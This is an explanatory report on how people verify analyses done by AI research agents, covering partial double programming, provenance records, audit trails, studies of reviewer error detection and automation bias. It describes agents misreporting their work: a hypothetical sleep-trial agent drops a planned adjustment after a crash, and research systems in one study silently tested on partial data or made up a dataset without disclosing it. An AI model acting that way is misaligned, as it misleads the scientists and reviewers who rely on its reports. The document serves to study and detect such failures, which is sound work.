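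The check also rejected correct analyses. On a set of easier statistical tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 81% of the time on average, but the inspector never reproduced more than 53.5% of its analyses. So a correct analysis failed the check in more than a quarter of the tasks, perhaps because the workflow left out details the inspector needed. Newer models may write fuller workflows, but a match between two programs still won't be evidence about the plan behind them.

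The clinic could instead give the second analyst only the question and the data. That analyst might keep the patients without recordings, or ask why there are so many of them, and so expose the fault in the plan. But the two results can also differ for many legitimate reasons, as they did in most of Holtdirk and colleagues' studies, and an expert must then separate errors from reasonable differences of method. A shared plan makes disagreements easy to interpret but hides errors in the plan. It usually takes less work to have someone who knows the patients read the plan before either programmer starts.

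### Rebuilding only the critical steps

Writing all the code twice takes a lot of work, and much of an analysis doesn't need it. Finnemeyer and Phares recommend judging each output by how likely a programming error is and how much harm it would do, and reserving full double programming for outputs that rank high on both. A figure that shows whether a drug works and is built from several derived variables would qualify. A plain listing of side effects would get a lighter check.

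For the sleep trial, a second programmer could rebuild three things: the list of eligible patients, the hours of sleep for each patient, and the difference between the groups. This would expose the zeros and the missing age adjustment if the second version handled both correctly. A reader or an ordinary test can check the table formatting and the figures. At Moorfields, rebuilding only the selection of eyes would have revealed the missing ones.

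A partial rebuild has to start from the raw data. If the second programmer starts from the agent's cleaned table, where missing recordings have already been replaced with zeros, both versions will include those zeros in their averages. Participants in a workshop held by Gamble and colleagues raised this issue about validation in general, asking whether it should begin when the statistician extracts the data or later.

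Gamble and colleagues also warn against always choosing the main outcome to duplicate, as many British units do. A complicated derived variable or an important secondary outcome may carry a greater risk of error but never be programmed a second time. Full duplication makes more sense when the code is new, when many steps feed into one another, or when an error could harm patients. When only a few steps lead from the raw data to the conclusion, a second programmer can rebuild those steps and leave the rest of the analysis to tests and data contracts.

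## Provenance records and audit trails

When a second programmer's result differs from the agent's, someone has to work out which data, code and settings produced each one. Provenance records and audit trails hold that information. A reviewer still has to notice a suspicious number, but can then use the records to trace it back to the step where it went wrong. The records also preserve events that the finished files no longer show, such as the crash and rerun omitted from one Moorfields summary.

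### Tracing one number to the raw file

Suppose the sleep clinic's draft contains a bar chart in which the drug group sleeps 6.30 hours, with an error bar, and a reviewer wants to know where 6.30 comes from. With a full record, the trace might go like this:

1. The reviewer computes the hash of the chart file and finds the same hash in the record, next to the run that drew the chart. Nobody has altered the chart since.
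2. The record gives the version of the script and the environment, meaning the versions of the programming language, its packages and the operating system. The reviewer reruns that script in that environment and gets 6.30 again.
3. The error bar comes from 1,000 random resamples of the patients. The reviewer's error bar matches exactly because the record includes the random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws.
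4. The script read a cleaned table of 200 rows. The tool calls, which list every command the agent ran and what came back, include the command that made this table from the wristband export.
5. The log also contains a failed run. An earlier script marked the zeros as missing and adjusted for age, but the statistical model crashed on the missing values. The agent then removed the line that marked the zeros, replaced the model with a plain average and ran the script again.
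6. The prompts include the instruction to leave out patients with no recording, so the clinic's instructions did not cause the error.
7. The hash of the export that the agent opened differs from the hash of the file that came off the wristbands. The log of manual edits explains the difference: a nurse had corrected one mistyped patient number. Without that entry, the reviewer would know only that the file had changed.
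8. The original export contains the drug group's ten zeros, and averaging them in with the other recordings gives 6.30.

A reviewer could have seen from the final script alone that the zeros went into the average. The failed run also shows how they got there and leads the reviewer to the missing age adjustment, because the same hasty repair caused both defects.

The record has to contain the agent's script as well as the prompt, because an agent that receives the same prompt twice may write two different scripts. Developers of research agents often publish the system's code but not the record of its runs. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 working systems that automate parts of research, mostly in computing. Of these, 83% came with public code, but only 38% with the seeds or execution traces that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run.

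### Why a notebook is not enough

Many scientists would offer a Jupyter notebook as their record. A notebook combines blocks of code, called cells, with explanatory text and the results of each cell. The user can run the cells in any order, and the computer keeps the results in memory until the session ends.

Suppose the clinic's notebook has one cell that loads the table, one that marks the zeros as missing and one that averages the drug group. The agent runs all three and gets 7.0 hours. If it then deletes the middle cell, the notebook still displays 7.0, but anyone who runs it from the top gets 6.30. Running a cell twice can also cause errors. If a cell divides minutes by 60, the first run turns 420 minutes into 7 hours and the second turns the 7 into 0.12, although the division appears only once on the page. Programmers use the term "hidden state" for what is in memory but not visible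 in the notebook. Jupyter numbers the cells in the order they ran, so a reviewer can take a gap in the numbers as a warning, but can't recover the deleted code from it.

In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2023) tried to rerun published notebooks automatically. They found 27,271 notebooks associated with 3,467 publications. Of the 22,578 written in Python, 15,817 listed the packages they needed in a standard file, and those packages could still be installed for 10,388. Only 1,203 of those, about 12%, ran to the end without an error. The results were identical to the saved ones in 879 notebooks and different in the other 324.

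These figures don't show how often cell order or hidden state was the cause. Samuel and Mietchen attribute most failures to poor documentation of the packages, and a person might have repaired many of those notebooks by hand. The 324 notebooks with different results should worry a reviewer more, because they ran without an error message. Some of the differences may be harmless, such as a new date or an unseeded random number, but someone has to check each one.

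A reviewer can expose hidden state in a notebook with little effort by clearing the memory, running every cell from the top and comparing the results with the saved ones. This rerun does not show the prompts, failed runs, deleted cells or anything the agent did outside the notebook.

### W3C PROV and PROV-AGENT

The clinic's trace passes through a wristband, a spreadsheet, several scripts and a language model, and each may produce a log in its own format. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a common model called PROV so that such records can be combined. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes PROV's three core classes. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process, and an agent is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity. A PROV agent can therefore be the clinic's statistician or an AI system.

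PROV connects the three with standard relations. The clinic's chart "wasGeneratedBy" the plotting run, which "used" the cleaned table and "wasAssociatedWith" the AI agent. A reviewer can follow these links backwards from the chart to the raw file, or forwards from the cleaned table to find every other figure that contains the same zeros.

PROV has no specific class for a prompt or a call to a language model, so Souza and colleagues added both in PROV-AGENT. It links each tool that an AI agent runs to the model calls that informed it, and each call to its prompt, its response, and the model's name and settings. The response and the resulting decision are entities, just as data files are, so a result can be traced back to its inputs even where a model made a choice.

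The demonstration imitates a metal 3D-printing process under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of metal, sensors collect data, a physics model predicts what different settings would do, a program scores the options, and OpenAI's GPT-4o model picks one. Each decision feeds into the next, so one bad choice could affect every later layer. Souza and colleagues show how five kinds of query would work, such as retrieving the prompt behind a surprising decision, or tracing bad data back to its origin and forward to the results it affected. Their evaluation, which they call preliminary, shows that the links these queries need exist, but it doesn't measure how many errors people find with them.

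*LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a provenance record from a chemistry calculation. It lists the input molecular fragments and energies, the resulting energy of one carbon-hydrogen bond, the start and end times, the computer that ran the calculation, and the status "finished". A large project produces far more records than a person can read, so the paper's system lets scientists ask questions in ordinary English, which a language model translates into database queries. A mistranslated query may return the wrong records without an error message, so a reviewer should read the query along with the answer.

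### Starting from the claim

A reviewer usually starts with a sentence in the draft and has to search a log of execution steps to find what supports it. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose giving every claim its own record. The record links the claim to its evidence, if possible down to the row and value, and to the verdict of a checker, which may be a program or a person. In one of their examples, a draft reports a score of 87.4, the checker finds 84.7 in the results table, and the claim fails. With these records, a reviewer can list the claims in the final text that failed or have no evidence, and start with those.

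The proposal keeps the origin of a sentence separate from its support. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works related to agent traces, makes the same distinction, noting that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. For instance, an agent might write that a drug is safe because an earlier draft said so, but that draft isn't evidence that the drug is safe.

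At the sleep clinic, a claim-centred record would catch some of the defects. It would link the claim that the drug makes no difference to the difference of −0.07 hours in the results table. A checker that compared only numbers would pass this claim, even though the average still included the zeros. Comparing "adults with insomnia" with the ages in the patient table could show that every patient was over 65. Someone would still have to trace the results table back to the raw file to find the zeros.

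Yin and colleagues present a design but have not tested it on reviewers. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) built a similar working system, *LEDGER*, which runs alongside a coding agent and keeps an unaltered copy of the session transcript. A separate AI agent then groups the entries into steps and phases, and adds labelled links such as "produces", "checked_by" and "supports". The reviewer clicks on a claim and follows the links to the plots, tables and commands behind it.

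Two case studies illustrate how a reviewer could use LEDGER's graph. In the first, an agent analysed hourly air-quality measurements and reported the typical daily pattern. The graph connected the final report to its tables and plot, and to a first run that crashed because an optional package was missing, the repairs, and the successful rerun. In the second, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The agent checked how the function should handle missing nodes only after it had passed its tests, then added a safeguard and another test. In its final message, the agent mentioned one passing run, while the graph showed which test covered which behaviour. The case studies included no planted errors and no trial with outside users.

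The graph can also be wrong. LEDGER copies the transcript mechanically, but the second agent decides which entries belong together and which evidence supports a claim, and Kim and colleagues warn that its choices may be incomplete, unstable or mistaken. If a claim has no supporting link, either the first agent never did the work or the second one overlooked it. The reviewer therefore has to open the original entries for any claim that matters, which reduces the time the graph saves.

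### Who decided what in the VISION-CC experiments

The files an instrument routinely saves are a poor record of who or what controlled it. *Beyond FAIR Data* (Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 118,000 time-stamped records from several years of work with a scanning probe microscope, which examines a surface with a fine tip. Half the measuring time fell outside 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., so the instrument often ran unattended, but the files don't show whether a person, a script or an AI agent controlled it. They also omit failed operations, unsaved adjustments and the reasons for decisions. Kalinin and colleagues could match only about a fifth of the records to a particular material. Scientists have to record this information during the experiment because they can't reconstruct it later.

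*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes VISION-CC, a team of AI agents that runs on Anthropic's Claude Code. In three sessions at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, totalling more than 50 active hours, one scientist directed the agents as they mapped films of nanoparticles with X-rays. A lead agent passed the scientist's goals to specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew the plots. The system saved every message. An auditing agent later used the messages to identify the ideas, decisions, findings and corrections, and who had contributed each one.

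The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but had much more influence than that suggests. For ideas settled in a later message, the lead agent made 53 to 58% of the decisions, depending on the session, and the scientist made 31 to 38%. Many of the lead agent's decisions were on its own ideas. When participants decided on someone else's idea, the scientist made just over half of the decisions.

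The transcripts also show how the team caught errors. The scientist had asked for measurement points as little as 0.01 millimetres apart, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was in place. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid, and the agent that chose the positions found and fixed the fault in its code. A reviewer who read the log only as far as the confirmation would have believed that the setting worked. The agents also caught the scientist's errors, including a value that was wrong by a factor of ten. In 59 to 68% of corrections, more than one participant was involved in making, catching or fixing the error.

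Language models assigned the labels behind all these percentages. Luthra and colleagues checked samples of the labels using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. On the main purpose of a message, the system's labels agreed with those of two human annotators at 0.44 and 0.48, and the two humans agreed with each other at 0.47, on a sample that deliberately included hard cases. A human annotator who checked whole chains, such as an error with its catch and its fix, confirmed 62 to 86% of them. The overall pattern held when the researchers counted only the chains that two OpenAI models had both confirmed. The labels are good enough for describing how a team works, but a reviewer who wants to find out who approved a particular exclusion should read the messages. The results also come from only one scientist at one instrument.

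### What a complete log leaves open

A log can show exactly what an agent did, but not whether the method was right. If the clinic's agent followed the plan and dropped the patients without recordings, even a perfect log would not show that dropping them makes the drug look better than it is.

A log also doesn't establish why the agent made a choice. Suppose the clinic's agent wrote that it left out the age adjustment because the two groups were of similar age. The log shows that the model had crashed a moment earlier, which makes another explanation more likely but doesn't prove it. The agent's stated reason is generated text, like the rest of its output. Luthra and colleagues likewise say they inferred the agents' self-corrections from messages and actions, not from internal reasoning.

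Researchers can sometimes find out what influenced an AI system's choice by repeating the run under different conditions. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) asked Agent Laboratory, a system that automates machine-learning research, to choose four test datasets from a list of 20. They shuffled the list before each of 1,000 runs. The system made a choice in 945 runs, and in 82% of those it took the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were. The log of any one run would have shown four datasets and perhaps a sensible reason for choosing them, but not this pattern.

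A log also covers only the environment it monitors. The agent's log could not record the edits that the nurse at the clinic made to the export in a spreadsheet. Comparing the hash of each input with that of the original file will expose a changed file, but it won't reveal missing runs. A researcher could run an agent ten times and hand over only the log of the run with the best result. Even a monitored session can have gaps in its log, and Kim and colleagues note that LEDGER's triggers may miss some of an agent's tool calls.

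Someone could also rewrite the log afterwards. One protection is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. Someone who controls the whole log could still rebuild the chain from the altered entry onwards, unless somebody outside the project holds a copy of the latest hash. Wang and colleagues found that the works they surveyed seldom reported tamper-evident traces.

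In regulated research, the law already requires some of these records. The US Food and Drug Administration's regulation on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry, and the organisation must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the date and time, and the signature's meaning, such as review or approval. In a system that follows these rules, the nurse's correction would appear beside the old patient number. The audit-trail clause doesn't mention prompts, random seeds or the reasons for analytical choices, so a company that records only what the clause lists will lack much of what the clinic's reviewer used.

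### Whether records help reviewers find errors

Luo and colleagues measured how much the records help an automated auditor. They studied Agent Laboratory and a similar system, The AI Scientist v2, on an invented classification task that neither could have seen in training. In one run, Agent Laboratory tested its method on only part of the data, and in another it made up a new dataset. Neither resulting paper disclosed the change, but both changes were visible in the code and logs.

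They then had a language model judge whether research outputs contained flaws of this kind. With only the finished paper, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. Records can therefore help reveal flaws that are not apparent from the paper alone.

A language model can read thousands of log entries without getting tired, so this result may not apply to people. Luo and colleagues also measured accuracy, not speed. The evaluations of PROV-AGENT, LEDGER and VISION-CC did not time human reviewers with and without the records either, so none of this work shows that people find errors faster when they have such records. Yin and colleagues suggest testing this by giving reviewers AI-written manuscripts with or without claim-centred traces, then comparing how long they take to find unsupported claims and how well they agree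 on the causes. They accept that the traces are worth having only if they reduce reviewers' work.

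## What human reviewers catch and miss

Provenance records can help a reviewer trace a suspicious number to its cause, but only after someone notices that it looks wrong. Researchers measure how often people notice errors by giving them work that contains errors the researchers already know about. Most of these experiments used material such as published code written by people or medical manuscripts with planted flaws, rather than an agent's scientific analysis, so their detection rates are only a rough guide to how well a scientist would check an agent's work.

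### A day with someone else's code

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) report on seven one-day events that they held in 2024 with 288 researchers, from master's students to professors. They formed 103 teams at random, usually of three people, and randomly gave each team one of three sets of rules:

- The 33 human-only teams could not use any AI tool.
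- The 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked.
- The 35 AI-led teams had to leave the work to ChatGPT. They could upload the article, data and code to it and run the code it wrote, but the rules forbade them to read these materials themselves.

Each team received a published article in economics, political science or psychology, along with its data and code. The organisers knew of coding errors in these articles but had not made them public. In seven hours, the teams had to reproduce a few chosen results, look for coding errors, and suggest two further analyses to test how robust the results were. An error counted as major if it could in theory affect the article's claims, for example by changing the outcome variable.

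Human-only teams found an average of 1.70 major errors, AI-assisted teams 0.74 and AI-led teams 0.23. The averages for minor errors were 1.00, 1.40 and 0.69. A few teams with long lists of errors raised some of these averages. Among human-only teams, the standard deviation for major errors was 2.57, well above the average.

The next table compares the other teams with the human-only teams, adjusting for team size, event, software, seniority and mode of attendance. The ranges are 95% intervals. The last three rows sort the errors by where they occurred.

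| Errors found per team | Average, all teams | AI-assisted minus human-only | AI-led minus human-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 0.87 | −1.02 (−1.74 to −0.30) | −1.34 (−2.02 to −0.66) |
| Minor | 1.03 | 0.31 (−0.46 to 1.08) | −0.33 (−1.03 to 0.37) |
| Data preparation, such as a wrong merge | 0.79 | 0.00 (−0.53 to 0.53) | −0.41 (−0.99 to 0.17) |
| Regression, such as control variables that differ from the article's | 0.66 | −0.60 (−1.26 to 0.06) | −0.89 (−1.52 to −0.25) |
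| Transcription, such as 0.034 printed for −0.034 | 0.58 | −0.34 (−1.02 to 0.34) | −0.65 (−1.25 to −0.05) |

The human-only teams' lead over the AI-assisted teams in major errors is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment can't show which type of error accounts for the lead, because the intervals for all three types include zero, and Brodeur and colleagues call this breakdown exploratory. The lead may also depend on the software. Human-only teams that used Stata, a statistics package common in economics, found more major errors than all the other groups. The paper's intervals don't support the statement in its discussion that AI-led teams also found significantly fewer minor errors.

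These counts don't account for how many errors there were to find, so the organisers also calculated the share of known errors that each team missed, which averaged 85%. The adjusted differences imply that human-only teams found about 22% of the known errors, AI-assisted teams 18% and AI-led teams 7%. The four-percentage-point gap between human-only and AI-assisted teams could easily be due to chance (the interval runs from −5 to 14), so ChatGPT's help may have done less harm than the counts of major errors suggest. Teams also reported about one nonexistent error for every three real ones.

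Of the errors that human-only teams found, 63% were major, compared with 35% for AI-assisted teams. One possible reason is that people search less hard when a tool has already searched. In focus groups afterwards, AI-assisted participants said that ChatGPT had sped up their work. But the AI-assisted teams that reproduced their results took 93 minutes on average, compared with 82 for the human-only teams, a difference that could be due to chance.

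The experiment is indirect evidence about reviewing an AI-performed analysis, because the teams checked code that people had written. The code was for articles published in leading journals, so its errors had already escaped some scrutiny and may have been harder to find than those in a first draft. The AI-led results are also dated, because much more capable models have replaced the ones the teams used, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The human-only results don't have this problem, but they depend on the 12 articles, which were not a random sample, and on how hard people tried. Every participant became a co-author regardless of how well their team did, and Brodeur and colleagues suggest that researchers with no AI to blame may have tried harder.

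### Planted errors in medical manuscripts

A reviewer for a medical journal usually has less to work with than those teams, because a manuscript seldom comes with its code and data. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers, which they sent to reviewers over the course of the study. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33%. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers reviewed each paper, and the standard deviation for the first was 1.9 errors.

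Reviewers most often found biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting the paper pointed it out, compared with under 40% of the other reviewers. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors about a study's context.

The count may be low partly because journals want to know whether to publish a paper, and a reviewer can answer that after finding one fatal flaw. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a scientist describes reviewing a paper with eight planted errors for another BMJ test. The scientist listed three fatal flaws, wrote that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if the journal wanted a fuller list. The researchers would have scored this as three errors out of eight, although the reviewer might have found more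 if the journal had asked for all of them.

Early stopping can't explain all the misses. Biased randomisation was a good reason to reject the paper, yet more than 60% of the reviewers who did not reject it failed to mention this error. The replication teams had explicit instructions to look for errors and most of a day to do it, but they still missed most of the known ones.

Time and training seem to make only a modest difference. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, reports that trained reviewers in a BMJ trial spent 117 minutes on a manuscript, compared with 109 for untrained reviewers. Schroter and colleagues found that short training packages had a slight effect on error detection. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, found ten studies of reviewer training and concluded from those measuring error detection that training may slightly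 improve it. The later discussion of AI reviewers covers a 2026 rerun of the planted-error test with language models as the reviewers.

Reviewers also differ in which errors they find. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared the published reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. A second human reviewer raised only about 26% of the points the first had made. Some of this low overlap reflects what reviewers choose to mention rather than what they notice, but it suggests that a second reader can find errors the first one missed.

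### Analysts checking a chatbot's answers

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 analysts at a large software company inspect analyses written by Code Interpreter, OpenAI's data-analysis tool at the time. The study used ten short tasks with public data on subjects such as flights, films and shopping, and the AI's answers to eight were wrong. The analysts knew what each analysis was meant to find out. They could read the AI's explanation and code, and sort and filter the original table and every intermediate one.

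The analysts began 41 of their 52 checks by following the AI's procedure. On 31 occasions they noticed a possible error, and on 17 of those they then examined the data. For example, one analyst read in the AI's explanation that it had done the steps in the wrong order, found a second problem in the code, then looked at the final table to confirm the error.

Gu and colleagues don't report a detection rate, but their figures show that analysts noticed no problem in at least nine of the 39 checks of wrong answers. They noticed none in 18 of the 52 checks overall. Thirteen checks involved correct answers, and analysts raised a concern in at least four of those, so at most nine of the 18 involved correct answers. The analysts had good reason to be alert, since the tutorial had shown them an AI error minutes earlier.

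Following the AI's reasoning sometimes led people to accept its mistakes. In one task, the AI had to count how many different products customers bought in November and later returned, but it counted units instead. An analyst used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should look like, found that the table matched, and approved it. This is another example of correlated errors, because the analyst's expected answer came from the analysis under review. In another task, the AI counted each booking as a separate flight. A different analyst was suspicious of the resulting table of incoming flights but became more confident in it after comparing the AI's explanation and code with the data.

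Each session lasted only about an hour, and the analysts could not ask the AI any questions. A scientist checking an agent's work on familiar data might do better, but the analysis would usually be much longer and have more places for an error.

### Which errors people miss

Two more tests of medical reviewers allow a comparison by type of error. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites one that used an invented manuscript whose results did not support its conclusions. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of how often reviewers pointed out necessary information missing from reports of randomised trials. The table also includes the seven biostatisticians who were asked to look for discrepancies by the developers of PROVE, the program that checks trial tables for consistency.

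| Source | What people examined | Errors present | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROVE's developers | Tables from simulated cancer trials, for up to an hour | Planted discrepancies | 47% |
| Schroter and colleagues | Medical manuscripts | Planted major errors of method | 29–33% |
| *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* | An invented manuscript | A conclusion that the results did not support | 32% of reviewers noticed |
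| Brodeur and colleagues, human-only teams | Article, data and code, for up to seven hours | Known coding errors | About 22% |
| *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* | Reports of randomised trials | Missing information | About 20% |

These studies used different people, materials and instructions, so the order of the rows is weak evidence of which errors are hardest to find. But people seem to miss more than half of the errors in all these settings.

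Missing information has the lowest rate in the table, which fits the common belief that people notice a wrong step more easily than an absent one, but no study here compared the two in the same documents. The replication experiment doesn't separate them either, because its data-preparation category includes both wrongly merged tables and uncleaned variables. One of the chatbot tasks suggests otherwise. The AI left out products sold under the name "Nivea Men" when it listed the top five Nivea products. All four analysts who checked this answer noticed a problem, and at least two identified the missing brand. They could see it because the interface showed the original table beside the answer. Omissions may be hard to find mainly when the reviewer has nothing to compare the work with. At the sleep clinic, a colleague who reads only the script could easily overlook the missing age adjustment,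 but the plan explicitly mentions it.

Readers can find some errors in the output with arithmetic alone. For example, a table in the replication paper's accepted manuscript wrongly labels the figures in brackets as standard errors. The human-only teams' success rate at reproducing the results was 31 out of 33, and the figure in brackets beside it is 0.242. That is the standard deviation for such a rate, and the standard error would be about 0.04. The biostatisticians' rate of 47% also suggests that inconsistencies in tables are easier to find than errors in code, although the discrepancies in their case were simple, such as a percentage that didn't match its count.

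Reproducing a result is weak evidence that the code is correct. In the replication experiment, 94% of human-only teams reproduced the chosen results, but as a group these teams found only about a fifth of the known errors. The organisers had reproduced the results beforehand, so they knew that faulty code could still give the published numbers. Analysts in the chatbot study noticed problems in the original data, the intermediate tables, the code and the written explanation, so the study did not favour one kind of evidence.

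In the planted-error trial, reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other planted error, though it undermines a whole trial. The results therefore don't show that people catch local slips and miss wrong assumptions. Medical researchers learn to look for biased randomisation, which may matter more than the size of the mistake. A little evidence suggests that reviewers do worse with assumptions they don't think to question, like the one behind the sleep clinic's rule to drop patients who have no recording. Arthur, in *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, examined the reviews of 12 articles and found that reviewers dealt better with errors in a study than with errors in the beliefs behind it. Twelve articles from one journal are too few to establish a general rule, and people can disagree about whether a belief is wrong.

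### What domain knowledge adds

A programmer can work out what a script does to a column of numbers, but judging what the numbers mean, how large they should be and which cases should be present takes knowledge of the subject. In the clinic's export of sleep data, a programmer can see that the average includes twelve zeros. The nurse who hands out the wristbands knows that a zero means nobody wore the wristband, not that the patient didn't sleep.

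Participants in the chatbot study used ordinary knowledge to catch several errors. One analyst checked a list of the most profitable Bollywood films and pointed out that "Jurassic World is not a Bollywood movie". Another, who had no experience with Python, thought that 2,800 flights into one city in a day "felt like a lot" and went back to the AI's procedure to find out why the number was so high. A manager who had never written any code noticed a problem in a hotel ranking by looking at the data. The AI had misread what one of the columns meant, a mistake that a programmer could also make while writing valid code.

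Programming skill helped analysts catch other errors. A software engineer who checked the flight analysis saw from the AI's explanation that it had filtered the data in the wrong order. Analysts who could not follow the code were often unsure whether to believe the intermediate tables, and one relied mainly on the original data for that reason. Analysts did not always need to know the language the AI used, though. Some worked out the steps they would have taken in SQL, a database query language, and compared them with the AI's.

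Domain knowledge helps reviewers least when a wrong answer is plausible. A sleep specialist who read only the clinic's results would probably accept them, but might notice the zeros in the list of individual recordings, where they stand out. An expert can also mistake a real discovery for an error, because both can look odd.

None of these studies measured the two skills separately. Gu and colleagues based their observations about background on analysts' behaviour and interviews, and 22 people are too few to estimate how much each skill contributes. In the replication experiment, the organisers matched teammates by software and by whether they attended in person, not by field, so the results don't show how well specialists would do on papers from their own field. Until someone runs that comparison, the clinic has good reason to use both kinds of reviewer and give them different material.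 The programmer can compare the script with the plan and print the table before and after each exclusion. The sleep specialist can then review the removed rows without reading the code.

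## Automation bias and complacency among reviewers

The sleep specialist will probably review the removed rows carefully the first time, but may only glance at them after twenty more sound analyses from the agent. How many errors reviewers catch therefore depends on how much they trust the source as well as on what they know. Researchers first described this problem in aviation and later in medicine, but they have seldom studied it among scientists.

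### Accepting a wrong answer or never looking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of doing one's own checking. Complacency is a failure to monitor an automated system closely enough, often because it has worked well so far. Suppose two reviewers sign off on the clinic's finding that the drug makes no difference. The first opens the recordings, sees the zeros, reads the agent's comment that some patients did not sleep that night, and signs. This reviewer shows automation bias by deferring to the agent despite contrary evidence. The second shows complacency by signing without opening the recordings. A rule that reviewers must open the recordings would help only the second reviewer.

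Researchers usually treated automation bias and complacency separately until Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and proposed a joint explanation based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people handle several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A scientist who supervises three agents while writing a grant application is in that position.

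In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguished automation bias from complacency by how the automated aid failed. After a run of correct advice, the aid either gave wrong advice, which triggers automation bias, or gave none when it should have, which reveals complacency. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) follows a different convention, in which automation bias covers both following wrong advice and missing a problem that the aid did not flag. A reviewer who approves the sleep analysis because every rule in the data contract passed has made the second error, since no rule checks for the age adjustment.

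### Why reviewers stop checking

A run of correct outputs can lead reviewers to trust later ones too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

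| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps include both the harm of bad advice and the loss of good advice, so they overstate the harm. Every radiologist also saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much of their trust came from seeing those suggestions.

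People may also keep trusting an AI after seeing it fail. Ding and colleagues cite a large behavioural study in which people who treated an AI as an authority on what would happen gave up guaranteed rewards, and the effect persisted even when its predictions failed.

Language models write up wrong results as confidently as correct ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that this increases automation bias, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested the idea directly. Work cited by *Trusting the Tool* offers indirect support, since people who received fluent assistance came away with a strong sense of understanding but learned the least.

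Checking also takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably. With an agent's analysis, even getting the evidence on screen can be slow. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientist who wanted to see an agent's cell boundaries laid over the tissue image and got a working view 24 minutes after the first failed attempt.

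People may also anchor on the first answer they see, adjusting their own estimate too little away from it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate in view. In 67 of 560 assessments, they crossed a 25% threshold to the AI's side. The change corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. The paper reports the 38 as an automation bias rate of about 7%, but the 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the experts gave in to wrong advice in more than 7% of the cases where they received it. Time pressure did not change the rate but made the experts' errors larger. Hugie and colleagues, summarising research on 28 experts doing this task, add that the experts gave more weight to an inaccurate AI estimate when it erred in the same direction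 as their own initial estimate. A reviewer who half expects the sleeping drug to fail may likewise find the agent's null result easy to believe.

People miss more errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, attributes this low-prevalence effect to people demanding stronger evidence before they report a target and giving up the search sooner. In *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), detection fell with the logarithm of a target's frequency and was worst for the rarest items. Some of the misses may be hasty responses, because people in another laboratory study caught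 their mistakes when they could correct their last answer.

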